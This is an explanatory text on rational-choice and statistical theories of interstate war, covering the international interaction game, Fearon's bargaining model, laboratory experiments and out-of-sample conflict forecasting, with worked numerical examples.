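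Arena thinks that leaders in the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa were playing a different game. The international interaction game treats each state as a unitary actor and leaves out civil violence. In the Correlates of War data, all the regions had similar numbers of civil wars between 1816 and 2007, but these two each had fewer than half as many wars between states as Europe. Rebellion was a much greater danger to their leaders than invasion, so a model that includes only foreign threats would mispredict their choices. Arena admits that he is generalizing broadly about entire regions over almost two centuries.

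His explanation accounts for a poor fit more easily than for a reversed one. If civil conflict only distracted leaders from foreign affairs, the game's predictions should have been uninformative. For the sign to flip, either something made war less likely in the cases where the game predicted it, or the reversal was a chance result of the small number of wars.

The failure may also be partly due to how researchers measured preferences. Most states in the Americas joined a single alliance, the Rio Treaty, in 1947. By the alliance measure, they had few disagreements from then on, and small differences in their remaining commitments could have decided the predictions. In that case, we could infer little from the failure about culture or civil war.

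Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If Arena is right, the game should work better for American and African governments in years when they faced little risk of rebellion. If Bennett and Stam are right, it should fail in those cases too. If the alliance measure is the problem, a different measure of agreement, such as votes at the United Nations, should improve the fit for the years that have such records.

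### Why an ordinary regression can misread strategic choices

Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, raised a problem that affects the study of war well beyond this one game. Researchers usually test theories of conflict with a logit regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of an event. In its usual form, the regression assumes that an increase in a variable either always raises the odds or always lowers them. This assumption can be badly wrong when governments anticipate each other's actions.

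Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, use about the simplest possible example. An attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to resist. The result is the status quo, capitulation or war. Each government picks the option with the higher value, but the value includes a random part that the researcher can't see. This part may represent mistakes, and Signorino's *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models* (2003) also covers the case in which it represents private information. With a standard choice for the random part, the probabilities are:

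P(resist) = 1 / (1 + e^(defender's value of capitulating − defender's value of war))

Value of attacking = P(resist) × attacker's value of war + (1 − P(resist)) × attacker's value of capitulation

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(value of status quo − value of attacking))

P(war) = P(attack) × P(resist)

Suppose the attacker values the status quo at 0, the defender's capitulation at +3 and war at −3. The defender values capitulating at 0, and its value for war depends on its strength. The table shows a weak, a middling and a strong defender. The last column gives the probabilities that an ordinary logit would estimate from a large sample with equal numbers of each type.

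| Defender's value for war | Defender resists | Attacker attacks | True chance of war | Logit estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 (weak) | 5% | 94% | 4% | 11% |
| 0 (middling) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| +3 (strong) | 95% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

War is most common when the defender is moderately strong, because weak defenders give in and nobody attacks strong ones. The logit can't represent a rise followed by a fall, so it shows almost no effect of the defender's strength, even though strength alone makes war about six times as likely against a moderately strong defender as against the weakest. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error, because it comes from the form of the equation.

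Signorino and Yilmaz show that similar mistakes can occur when the researcher studies only whether the attacker attacked. Under a wide range of reasonable conditions, a logit shows no effect for a variable that has one, or shows the opposite of its true effect.

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow note that states often fail to defend their allies when war comes, which makes alliances look unreliable. Alastair Smith showed that this is partly because aggressors choose to attack states whose allies they expect to stay out. Reliable alliances prevent such attacks, so they never appear in a list of wars.

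Signorino's solution is to build the regression from the game itself. The researcher replaces each value in the formulas with a weighted sum of measured variables, such as capabilities and alliance similarity. A computer then searches for the weights that make the historical outcomes most probable. Because the estimated probabilities come from the game, the probability of war can rise and then fall as the defender gets stronger.

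This approach also allows for errors that a strict equilibrium prediction leaves out. If the governments in the example made no mistakes and knew each other's values, a defender that valued war at −0.1 would capitulate, while one that valued it at +0.1 would resist, so the attacker would leave it alone. A tiny error in measuring the defender's strength would change the prediction completely, though neither prediction would be war. With the random part included, the chance of war is about 26% at −0.1 and 24% at +0.1.

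When Signorino reanalysed the international interaction game with his method, he found "at best modest empirical support" for it. His estimator still depends on the researcher having chosen the right game, so it cannot settle Arena's disagreement with Bennett and Stam. If leaders in Latin America were mainly worried about rebellion, the game would be the wrong one, and a better statistical method would still give misleading estimates.

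### Walt's criticism and the reply

Walt complained more broadly that formal theorists rarely tested their models at all. He counted 89 articles with formal models in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998, of which 35 had systematic evidence. The other 60% or so relied on deduction and anecdotes. Only 25 of the 94 formal manuscripts submitted to the *American Political Science Review* in the year to August 1997 included evidence, an even lower share.

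Walt chose *War and Reason* for close criticism because it included a serious effort to test its theory. His other main example was *The Balance of Power* (1989) by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. In their model, a threatened state can save itself by giving resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half the total, so war is never necessary. Walt found little sign of such transfers in the historical part of the book. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose also had to rule out some alliances for reasons outside the model, such as the Franco-German quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine.

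Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied that logical consistency has to come first, because a theory that contradicts itself can explain any evidence and so can't fail a test. They counted at least 25 explicit propositions in *War and Reason*, 19 of them new, and said the book tests 12 of the new ones. They also cited tested models that Walt had left out, including one by Woosang Kim and Morrow, who found that the speed at which a rival's power grows does not affect the likelihood of war. They also mentioned forecasts that Bueno de Mesquita had made with a different model, based on expert estimates.

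Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow have the stronger argument on whether others could check the book's results. Walt complained that the book explained its measures too thinly to follow, but Bennett and Stam rebuilt them and put them into the EUGene program.

The reply is less convincing about how well the theory did. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow wrote that Signorino's results show the theory faring "modestly at worst" and well at best, and they blamed the weaker results on measurement problems. Signorino's own summary of the same article describes modest support at most. Their other evidence was a 1998 conference paper by Alastair Smith. Using a demanding statistical test, Smith found that the international interaction game was the only theory of conflict whose predictions beat the null hypothesis. This supports the game, but beating the null hypothesis is a low standard.

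## How does the bargaining model explain war, and what have its tests found?

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's game gives governments a short list of possible outcomes, such as capitulation, negotiation and war. In the bargaining model, governments can divide whatever they are disputing in any way they like, and war happens when they fail to agree on a division. The central question is why the two sides didn't strike a deal beforehand, which Fearon raised against explanations based on positive expected utility. According to Lake and Wan, the bargaining approach has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks, and researchers now also apply it to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism.

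The model predicts fairly well what makes conflict more or less common, but it predicts poorly whether a particular dispute will end in war, even in a laboratory where researchers set the odds and the costs.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a stake of size 1, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are cA and cB, measured as shares of the stake. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

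Suppose they split the stake peacefully, with x for A and 1 − x for B. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, that is, if x is less than p + cB. So both sides prefer every split with x between p − cA and p + cB to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which has width cA + cB.

In the earlier example, A had a 0.45 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.10 by fighting, so the range runs from 0.35 to 0.55. Suppose A currently holds only 0.20. War is worth 0.35 to A, so A expects to gain from attacking, and under the rule in *The War Trap* it may attack. But B would rather give A up to 0.55 than fight, so B should avoid the war by raising A's share to at least 0.35.

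Changing p moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning were 0.75, the range would run from 0.65 to 0.85. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gets more of a settlement, but not the probability of war.

The result requires three assumptions, one of which is that the stake is divisible. Fearon thinks most stakes are, because states can pay each other or bring in other issues, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. The Spanish throne, whose disputed succession led to the Franco-Prussian War, looks indivisible, but in principle the two candidates could have taken turns on it. Fearon blames domestic politics for ruling out such a deal.

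Another assumption is that neither government enjoys gambling. If each side valued a share x at x², half the stake would be worth 0.25 to it, while a war with even odds and a cost of 0.10 would be worth 0.40. Each side would then insist on at least 63% of the stake, so no deal would be possible. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. The two theories disagree here, because the 1985 revision of *The War Trap* relied on differences in attitudes to risk.

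The remaining assumption is that both sides know there is a single true value of p, even if they are unsure what it is. When governments' estimates differ enough, the bargaining range can seem to disappear. Suppose A estimates its chance of winning at 0.75 and B estimates its chance at 0.60. With costs of 0.10 each, A wants at least 0.65 and B wants at least 0.50, for a total of 1.15 when there is only 1 to divide.

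### Private information

Rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of p, so Fearon argues that a rational disagreement about p must come from private information. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers expected an easy Russian victory, but the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't correct Russia's estimate by sharing this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

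Private information can also cause war when both sides agree on p. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.45 and its cost is 0.10, but A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.30, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Demanding 0.45 is safe, because B would accept it whatever its cost. If A demands 0.55, B will fight if its cost is below 0.10, which has a one-in-three chance. A then gets 0.55 two-thirds of the time and 0.35 the rest, an average of 0.483, which is more than the 0.45 from the safe demand.

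That is the best A can do, so a rational government would run a one-in-three risk of war for an average gain of about 3% of the stake. If A knew that B's cost was at most 0.10, it would make the safe demand and there would be no war. The balance of power doesn't change the risk in this example. If p were 0.75, A would demand 0.85, and the risk of war would still be one in three.

State A could ask state B how much it minds fighting, but B would gain by claiming to be ready for war whether or not it was, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments can make a threat more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. But according to Fearon, a signal separates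 determined governments from bluffers only if a bluffer would be afraid to send it, and such signals often raise the risk of war.

Fearon also reports some evidence against his own explanation. If governments often had private information about their strength, a rival's firmness in a crisis should make them less confident of winning. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way, although they often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may more often come from the difficulty of judging a complicated war, which is a limit on rationality.

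### Which results survive a change in the rules?

In the example above, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Real crises have no fixed rules about who makes offers or when talks end, and a model's results may depend on the rules its author chose. For example, small changes to the timing of offers can remove the trade-off between a bigger demand and a higher risk of war.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore looked for results that hold under any bargaining rules, as long as a crisis ends in settlement or war and either side can reject a settlement. They used the revelation principle, a theorem which shows that whatever a negotiating procedure achieves, a mediator could also achieve by asking each government for its private information under terms that give neither a reason to lie. If no such mediator can guarantee peace, no negotiating procedure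 can.

If the only uncertainty is about costs, a mediator can guarantee peace by always dividing the stake according to the known odds of winning. A gets p, its chance of winning, which is at least as good as its expected payoff from war, p − cA, whatever its cost. The same goes for B. Some procedures still lead to war, but under any procedure, a state with a higher cost of fighting faces no greater risk of war than one with a lower cost.

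Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong state beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two states of equal strength have even odds. A strong state therefore has a 70% chance of beating a rival of unknown strength, so with a cost of 0.05 it expects 0.65 from war.

If a procedure always ended in peace, a weak state could claim to be strong at no risk, so the procedure would have to give weak and strong states the same settlement on average. A strong state would fight if it expected less than 0.65, so each side would need at least that much. The two shares would add up to 1.30, but the stake is only 1. Every possible procedure therefore carries some risk of war, unless each side's cost of war is at least 0.20 or an outside party adds at least 0.30 to the stake. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally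 that war is always possible when states are uncertain about each other's strength and costs are low, and they show how outside subsidies can prevent it.

The general results show which changes make war more likely, but not by how much. The one-in-three risk in the previous example depends on A's right to make a single final demand, so it is not a sound forecast for a real crisis.

### Shifting power

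War can also happen when neither side has private information. Fearon argues that preventive war between rational states comes from a commitment problem, because nobody can hold a rising state to its promises once it is strong enough to demand more.

Suppose that the stake is worth 1 in every period, like a year's income from a territory, and that each period counts δ times as much as the one before. With δ = 0.9, holding the stake forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A wins a war fought now with probability p1 and a war fought in any later period with a higher probability, p2. The winner gets the stake in every period from then on. B's cost of fighting, cB, is measured in units of one period's stake.

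If B attacks now, it expects

(1 − p1) / (1 − δ) − cB

If B waits, A will give it just enough from the next period on to make it indifferent to fighting, which is worth (1 − p2) / (1 − δ) − cB at that point. The most A can offer in the current period is the whole stake, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × [(1 − p2) / (1 − δ) − cB]

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling gives the condition for a preventive attack:

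δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

A cannot take more than the whole stake, so B never gets less than zero in a peaceful period. If fighting later would be worth less than zero to B, B will accept getting nothing from then on, and waiting is worth 1. B then attacks now only if (1 − p1) / (1 − δ) − cB is greater than 1. With δ = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5, cB must be below 4.

| A's later chance of winning (p2) | δp2 − p1 | B attacks if its cost is below |
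| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | −0.005 | No war at any cost |
| 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 0.57 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| 0.58 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.220 | 4 |

The whole future stake is worth 10, so a cost of 4 is 40% of it. The limit matters a great deal for large shifts. Without it, the formula for p2 = 0.80 would have B attack at any cost below 22, more than twice the value of the stake.

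The model's prediction is very sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If p2 is 0.55, B would not attack even if war had no cost, but if p2 is 0.57, B would attack even at a cost of up to 1.3 years' worth of the stake. Raising p1 from 0.50 to 0.52 removes any reason for war at p2 = 0.57. The prediction also depends on δ, the weight on the future. At p2 = 0.57, a δ of 0.85 rules out war whatever its cost, while a δ of 0.95 leads to war if the cost is below 9.

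No measure of power is accurate to two percentage points, and the typing error described earlier in the data on Russia's military personnel moved a capability ratio by far more than that. A forecaster would do better to put a range on p2 and calculate the probability that the condition holds. If p2 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.65, that probability is about 56% when B's cost is 1 and about 41% when B's cost is 3.

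The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.57 in one period, B attacks if the cost of war is below 1.3. If it rises to 0.535 and then to 0.57 a period later, B doesn't attack, however low the cost of war is, because the condition fails at each step. The same condition applies in every period, with the current chance in place of p1 and the next one in place of p2. So with δ = 0.9, A's chance can grow by up to about 11% of its current value each period without giving B a reason to attack. At close to that rate, A's chance could rise from 0.50 to 0.91 in six periods (0.55, 0.61, 0.67, 0.74, 0.82, 0.91) without B attacking.

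B accepts this because A makes concessions in return. In the first of those six periods, A can keep only about 5% of the stake, plus a tenth of B's cost of fighting. Concessions can't prevent war when power shifts so quickly that even the whole current stake wouldn't compensate B. Sudden shifts are most plausible when a state is about to acquire a powerful new weapon, which is why later work applies this reasoning to attacks on nuclear programmes.

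Fearon stresses that in this model B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will attack later. He also points out that A may be better off giving away some of its new strength than being attacked for it. This is how he interprets the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well.

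A first-strike advantage can also create a commitment problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.60 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does, and each side's cost of war is 0.10. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.50, and B only if A gets at most 0.45, so no division keeps both from attacking. Yet both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attack at the same time. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large, and that they usually narrow the bargaining range and make other problems worse.

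### Is the start of a war unpredictable?

Gartzke argues that private information makes it impossible to predict which crises will become wars. He compares a crisis to a poker game. Players who could see each other's cards would have no reason to bet, so whatever makes one of them bet and lose must be hidden from the others.

In Gartzke's proof, two states with equal chances of winning a war bargain over $100. War would cost A $20 and B an amount that only B knows, equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum of no more than $50. A demands $50 plus B's average cost. B refuses if its actual cost is below that average, which happens half the time, so war is as likely as peace. He infers that states that meet all the conditions for war should fight about half the time, and that if they fight less often, governments must be consistently overestimating their rivals.

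The demand in this proof is too high, however. If B's maximum cost is $50, A would demand $75 under the proof and average $52.50, because half the time it would end up in a war worth $30. If A demanded $65 instead, B would refuse only 30% of the time, and A would average $54.50. If B's maximum cost is $20 or less, A does best to demand $50, and there is no war. The probability of war therefore rises from 0 to 30% as A becomes less sure of B's cost, and an outsider who knew how uncertain A was could predict that probability.

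A weaker version of the argument still holds. Even with perfect information about the odds, an outsider could not tell which of the Bs would fight. Forecasters may be able to say that one crisis has a 30% chance of war and another has almost none, but if private information is the cause, they are unlikely to do much better than that.

The historical record doesn't fit an even chance of war either. Only a handful of the roughly 300 militarized disputes of 1993 to 2001 became wars. Gartzke could answer that most of these disputes never met all the conditions for war. But the only known way to identify the ones that did is to see which led to war, so the prediction of an even chance is hard to test. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's 1986 result for European disputes is also some evidence against him, although they tested the model on the record it was meant to explain.

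Gartzke accepts several exceptions. Researchers can identify states with no reason or means to fight, and some pairs of states may be better than others at communicating their resolve. He also gives a reason to think wars over shifting power are rare. If fighting doesn't remove the commitment problem, only exhaustion would end the war, and the prospect of such a terrible war should make a deal more attractive.

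This reply is weaker if the war itself removes the source of the shift. If B destroys the industry or weapons programme that was making A stronger, the two sides may have no further shift to fight about and can settle. Fearon's model avoids the problem by assuming that the winner takes everything permanently, but most wars don't end that way. Judging whether preventive wars are rare requires historical evidence. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

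### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can't assign real states to rise or decline, but they can assign students to those roles in an experiment. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports one such experiment, run in Nanjing with 470 participants. Two players divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights. Fighting ends the game, cancels any earlier deal and gives the winner all 20 tokens, but each player pays 5 tokens. The declining player wins 80% of the time in the first stage and 30% in the second.

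A declining player who fights in the first stage expects 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage, and has no reason to offer anything later. Purely self-interested players should therefore always fight in the first stage. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. In each version, participants played 20 rounds, with a new partner each round unless otherwise noted in the table.

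| Version | Expected tokens from fighting early | Prediction | Early wars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player wins 70% early on | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat before each round | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
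| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 71.8% |

Most of the changes had the effect that the theory predicts. War was less common when the shift in power was smaller, when promises were binding and when fighting cost more. These differences were statistically significant but much smaller than the predicted difference between 0% and 100%.

The theory did badly as a yes-or-no forecast. Its predictions were right in about 52% of rounds, counting every round in all seven versions equally, while always predicting peace would have been right in about 57%. Much of the poor performance came from the versions with chat and repeated partners. Neither feature matters in the theory, but talking cut the war rate by about half.

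Some of the gap may come from attitudes to risk and fairness. In the original game, a declining player who fights has an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5. Many people would reasonably prefer a certain 10. An offer of 10 in the first stage also divides the 20 tokens evenly. When the rising player offered 10, 46.8% of declining players fought in the original game, 25.1% in the version with a smaller power shift, and 7.8% when fighting cost 9 tokens.

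The version with binding promises suggests another limit, which is that being able to make a promise helps only if the promise is good enough. In 42.2% of cases, the rising player offered fewer than 11 tokens in total. War followed 59.8% of these offers, compared with 31.8% of better ones. Binding promises benefited the declining players, while rising players earned no more than they did without them.

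Abbink and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, published by Tingley in 2011, that used a game of indefinite length. Tingley found more preventive wars when players gave the future more weight, as the condition for preventive attack implies.

These experiments are good tests of whether people follow the model's reasoning when they know the rules, but they are weaker evidence about governments. The players knew the exact odds of winning and risked a few yuan, while a government has to guess the odds and may be risking its survival. Abbink and colleagues warn that losing money in a laboratory is not like losing millions of lives. The effect of fighting costs is more likely to carry over to governments than the war rates are, since it also holds in every game Fey and Ramsay considered in which the uncertainty is about costs.

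### Evidence from history

In the simplest bargaining model, the balance of power doesn't affect the risk of war. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argued that it affects the risk indirectly, by changing how much states know. He used a game like the one described above, in which the challenger is unsure how much the defender will accept. In both his formal analysis and his data, information was most uneven when two states were close to equal in power, which made militarized conflict more likely.

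This result could help explain why capability ratios correlate with conflict, but this explanation is hard to separate from others because outsiders can't observe a government's uncertainty directly. Power transition theory, for example, also predicts more conflict near equality, but for a different reason.

The evidence on shifting power is mixed. Abbink and colleagues cite Graham Allison's study of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. That 75% rate is much higher than the rate for ordinary pairs of states, but it depends on which rivalries count. It is too high if the study left out cases in which one power overtook another without a noticeable challenge. The cases also cover long rivalries, so the rate isn't the risk of war in a given year.

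Kim and Morrow found that the speed of a rival's growth doesn't affect the likelihood of war. In the bargaining model speed does matter, but only when power shifts very fast. With δ = 0.9 for a year, a state that starts level with its rival would have to grow by more than 25% relative to it in a single year before the rival had any reason to attack. Few states do that in peacetime, so data on ordinary growth may contain almost no cases that could test the prediction. The capability index might also miss a sudden shift caused by a new weapon, and researchers have since built better measures of power.

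States also often change the division of a stake without negotiating. Dan Altman found that they more often seize land outright than win it by threats. This fits Fearon's game, in which A takes what it wants and B decides whether to fight over it. If A knows B's cost of fighting, it takes the most B will give up without a fight. If A doesn't know that cost, it risks taking so much that B fights.

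Land seizures make the theory harder to test, however. A researcher who looks only at threats and negotiations will miss many of the occasions on which states gained territory. Seizures also leave little record of what the victim would have conceded, so researchers can't easily check whether a deal was available. And if A grabs land because it expects B to back down, researchers can infer from the seizure what A believed about B, but not whether A had good reasons to believe it.

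Case studies can show how leaders reasoned, but they rarely isolate one cause. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia would become too strong, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it grew stronger. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth did not cause the war by itself but made Germany more willing to risk war.

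In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. The islands were a source of power, so giving them up would have weakened Finland in the next round of bargaining. The two countries went to war over islands that neither would otherwise have thought worth a war. Fearon mentions unpublished work in which he found that this mechanism leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in military power. If states can divide the land finely enough, they can adjust gradually and keep the peace, as in the example of six small shifts.

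Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits both explanations to some extent. Ukraine's army had been improving with Western help, and in December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership, which suggests a commitment problem. But the military aid had built up gradually over eight years, and Ukraine was not about to join NATO, so this explanation works in the model only if Russian leaders expected a much more sudden change. Russian forces also drove towards Kyiv in the first days as if they expected little resistance, which suggests that Russia misjudged Ukraine's strength or its willingness to fight.

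US officials publicly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine for weeks beforehand, so it was predictable. They relied on intelligence about Russian plans and troop movements, which is far more specific than anything in a dataset with one entry per pair of states per year. Ukraine's government played the warnings down in public. The two sides did not reach a deal even though the plans had been made public, so hidden intentions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gartzke's argument applies better to forecasts made months or years ahead from general facts about two states than to forecasts made from evidence that one of them is already preparing to attack.

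## How well do these theories predict conflicts they were not fitted to?

Statistical models of war usually use only general facts about two states, such as their power, alliances and past disputes, whereas the US officials who foresaw the invasion of Ukraine had more information. On cases not used to fit them, these models rank pairs of states by risk much better than chance, but they miss most conflicts or raise many false alarms. A record of who has fought recently tends to identify the most dangerous pairs better than power, trade or type of government does.

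### What rarity does to an accurate test

According to Cranmer and Desmarais, more than a million wars between two states could have happened since 1816, and fewer than 1,000 did. Suppose the numbers were exactly a million and 1,000, and a test correctly classified 90% of the wars and 90% of the peaceful cases.

| | War | Peace | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test gives an alarm | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
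| Test gives no alarm | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms are right, or 0.9%. An alarm still raises the risk of war from one in 1,000 to about one in 112, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 9,000. For half of its alarms to be right, the test would have to classify about 99.91% of peaceful cases correctly. Someone who always predicted peace would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the test, so overall accuracy is not a useful way to compare them.

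Precision and recall are more helpful measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of wars for which the model gave an alarm. The test above has a recall of 90% and a precision of 0.9%. Most models produce a probability for each case, so an analyst has to choose a cutoff above which a probability counts as an alarm. Lowering the cutoff catches more wars but usually makes precision worse.

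Researchers often score a model across all cutoffs with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the share of peaceful cases that set off a false alarm. The area under this curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen war a higher probability than a randomly chosen peaceful case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The test in the table scores 0.90, which is misleadingly high because its 99,900 false alarms are only 10% of the peaceful cases.

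Cranmer and Desmarais prefer a curve that plots precision against recall and ignores the peaceful cases that the model got right. The area under it is roughly the model's average precision across levels of recall, and guessing scores no more than the base rate, about 0.001 in this example. They overstate their case when they write that a model that never predicted war would do well on the ROC curve. It would do well on overall accuracy, but the area under its ROC curve would be 0.5 because it can't rank any case above another.

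### Forecasting conflict between states

Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, made one of the first serious attempts to forecast disputes outside the data used to fit a model. They fitted two models to militarized disputes from 1947 to 1985 and tested them on 1986 to 1989. They included only pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, so disputes were more common than among all pairs, with 84 new ones in 2,482 dyad-years (3.4%).

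Both models used the same variables, including contiguity, alliances, the balance of capabilities, democracy and the years since the last dispute. One was an ordinary logit. The other was a neural network that combined about 25 logit curves, so the effect of each variable could depend on all the others. Beck and colleagues counted a forecast as an alarm if the probability was above 50%.

The logit never gave a probability that high, so it predicted none of the 84 disputes. The neural network predicted 14 of them (16.7%), and the published percentages imply that it also gave 14 false alarms. Half of its alarms were therefore right, although only 3.4% of the pairs had a dispute. The two models had the same overall accuracy, with 2,398 of the 2,482 cases right, because the network's 14 correct alarms were offset by its 14 false ones.

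With only 84 disputes, the network's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%. It caught 25.3% of the disputes in the years used to fit it, so its recall fell by about a third on new years. The logit's zero depends partly on the cutoff, because a lower one would have produced some alarms. Beck and colleagues answer that no cutoff would bring the logit close to the network.

They explain the difference with a conjecture that the causes of conflict have large effects for a few pairs of states and almost none for thousands of others. Slightly less democracy in Swaziland or Saint Lucia would barely change the chance that the two go to war, because they have no reason or means to fight. The same change in Iran or Iraq might matter a great deal. The logit averages these effects, giving each variable almost the same small effect for every pair.

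In the network's estimates, the probability of a dispute between pairs already at high risk also rises and then falls as the balance of capabilities changes. The pattern is similar for how closely two states' alliances match. Beck and colleagues point out that the strategic models of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman and of Signorino predict this pattern. This is some of the better evidence for such models, since an ordinary logit misses it.

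Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski reanalysed the data and reported in 2004 that neural networks do not perform substantially better than a logit or a similar simple method. FORRT's replication catalogue, in its entry *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, lists their reanalysis as a failed replication. Beck, King and Zeng wrote in their reply, *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, that their critics often erred, but that the critics' analyses were consistent with the conjecture and that both sides wanted forecasts of new cases to be a standard test. The 17% is therefore better evidence that some disputes are predictable than that a neural network is the way to predict them.

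Cranmer and Desmarais set a harder task, forecasting which states would start a conflict with which others, among all pairs of states, in each year from 1979 to 2001. They compared three sets of variables. The first came entirely from the record of recent conflicts. The second contained the usual explanations, such as joint democracy, trade, shared membership of international organizations, the capability ratio, distance and alliances. The third combined the two. They tested each set with four statistical methods, using conflicts from the previous one, five or ten years.

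The conflict record yields other variables besides whether two states have fought each other. One multiplies the number of conflicts the possible attacker has started by the number in which the possible target was attacked. If one state has started three conflicts and another has been attacked in two, the pair scores six, even if they have never fought each other. Others record how many opponents two states have in common and whether they belong to the same cluster of states that fight among themselves.

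The best model used only five years of conflict history. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly over 0.07, while guessing would have scored well under 0.01. Adding the usual explanations of conflict generally made the forecasts worse, and using them alone generally gave the worst results. Models using five or ten years of history almost always did better than those using one. The differences between statistical methods were too small to be sure of, because there were only 23 yearly scores to average and they varied a lot.

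An area of 0.07 under the precision-recall curve means that, averaged over different levels of recall, about one alarm in 14 is right. Cranmer and Desmarais describe this as correctly predicting about 7% of the conflicts that occurred, which isn't quite accurate, because an analyst could catch many more by accepting a large number of false alarms.

The models look much better when judged by the area under the ROC curve, which is around 0.9, but their order reverses: those with power, trade and democracy beat those with only past conflict. This is probably because the former also include distance and contiguity, which separate pairs of states that could fight from the thousands that never will and so improve the ranking of pairs over the whole list. Recent conflict is probably more useful for picking out a few very dangerous pairs at the top, where a forecaster would look for warnings.

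One of their statistical methods, which drops variables that don't help prediction, regularly dropped the capability ratio, defensive alliances, trade dependence, joint democracy and whether a pair of states included a major power. The first two are close to the ingredients of the score in *The War Trap*, so the result weakens the case for forecasting with that score. It is less damaging to the bargaining model, because in the simplest version of that model the balance of power has no effect on the risk of war.

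Recent conflict may predict war well because it stands in for many of the things that the theories describe and researchers can't measure directly. Two states that fought last year probably have something to fight over, can reach each other and have governments that at least once preferred fighting to the available deal. The success of past conflict as a predictor therefore doesn't show that governments fail to weigh costs and gains. Cranmer and Desmarais think the low score could mean either that the data are too noisy for anyone to do much better, which would fit Gartzke's argument about unpredictability, or that researchers are missing a major cause of war.

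The standard data, the Correlates of War Project's record of disputes, ends in 2014, so these tests are hard to repeat on recent wars. As a rough check, a forecaster who flagged every pair of states with a conflict in the previous five calendar years would have flagged the pairs in three recent wars. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict for eight years before the 2022 invasion. India and Pakistan, which fought for four days in May 2025, had exchanged fire across the line dividing Kashmir as recently as 2020. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, a year before their twelve-day war.

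The same rule would probably have missed Thailand and Cambodia, whose fighting in July 2025 was their most serious since 2011. It would have flagged India and Pakistan in most years since independence, nearly all of which passed without a war. Because these four cases are hand-picked and all are conflicts that happened, they can show only that the rule still has some recall, not how precise it is.

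### Forecasting civil war

Researchers have tested forecasts of civil war more often, and these tests show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010) that large statistical studies of conflict had found many significant relationships but gave little accurate guidance about where conflict would start.

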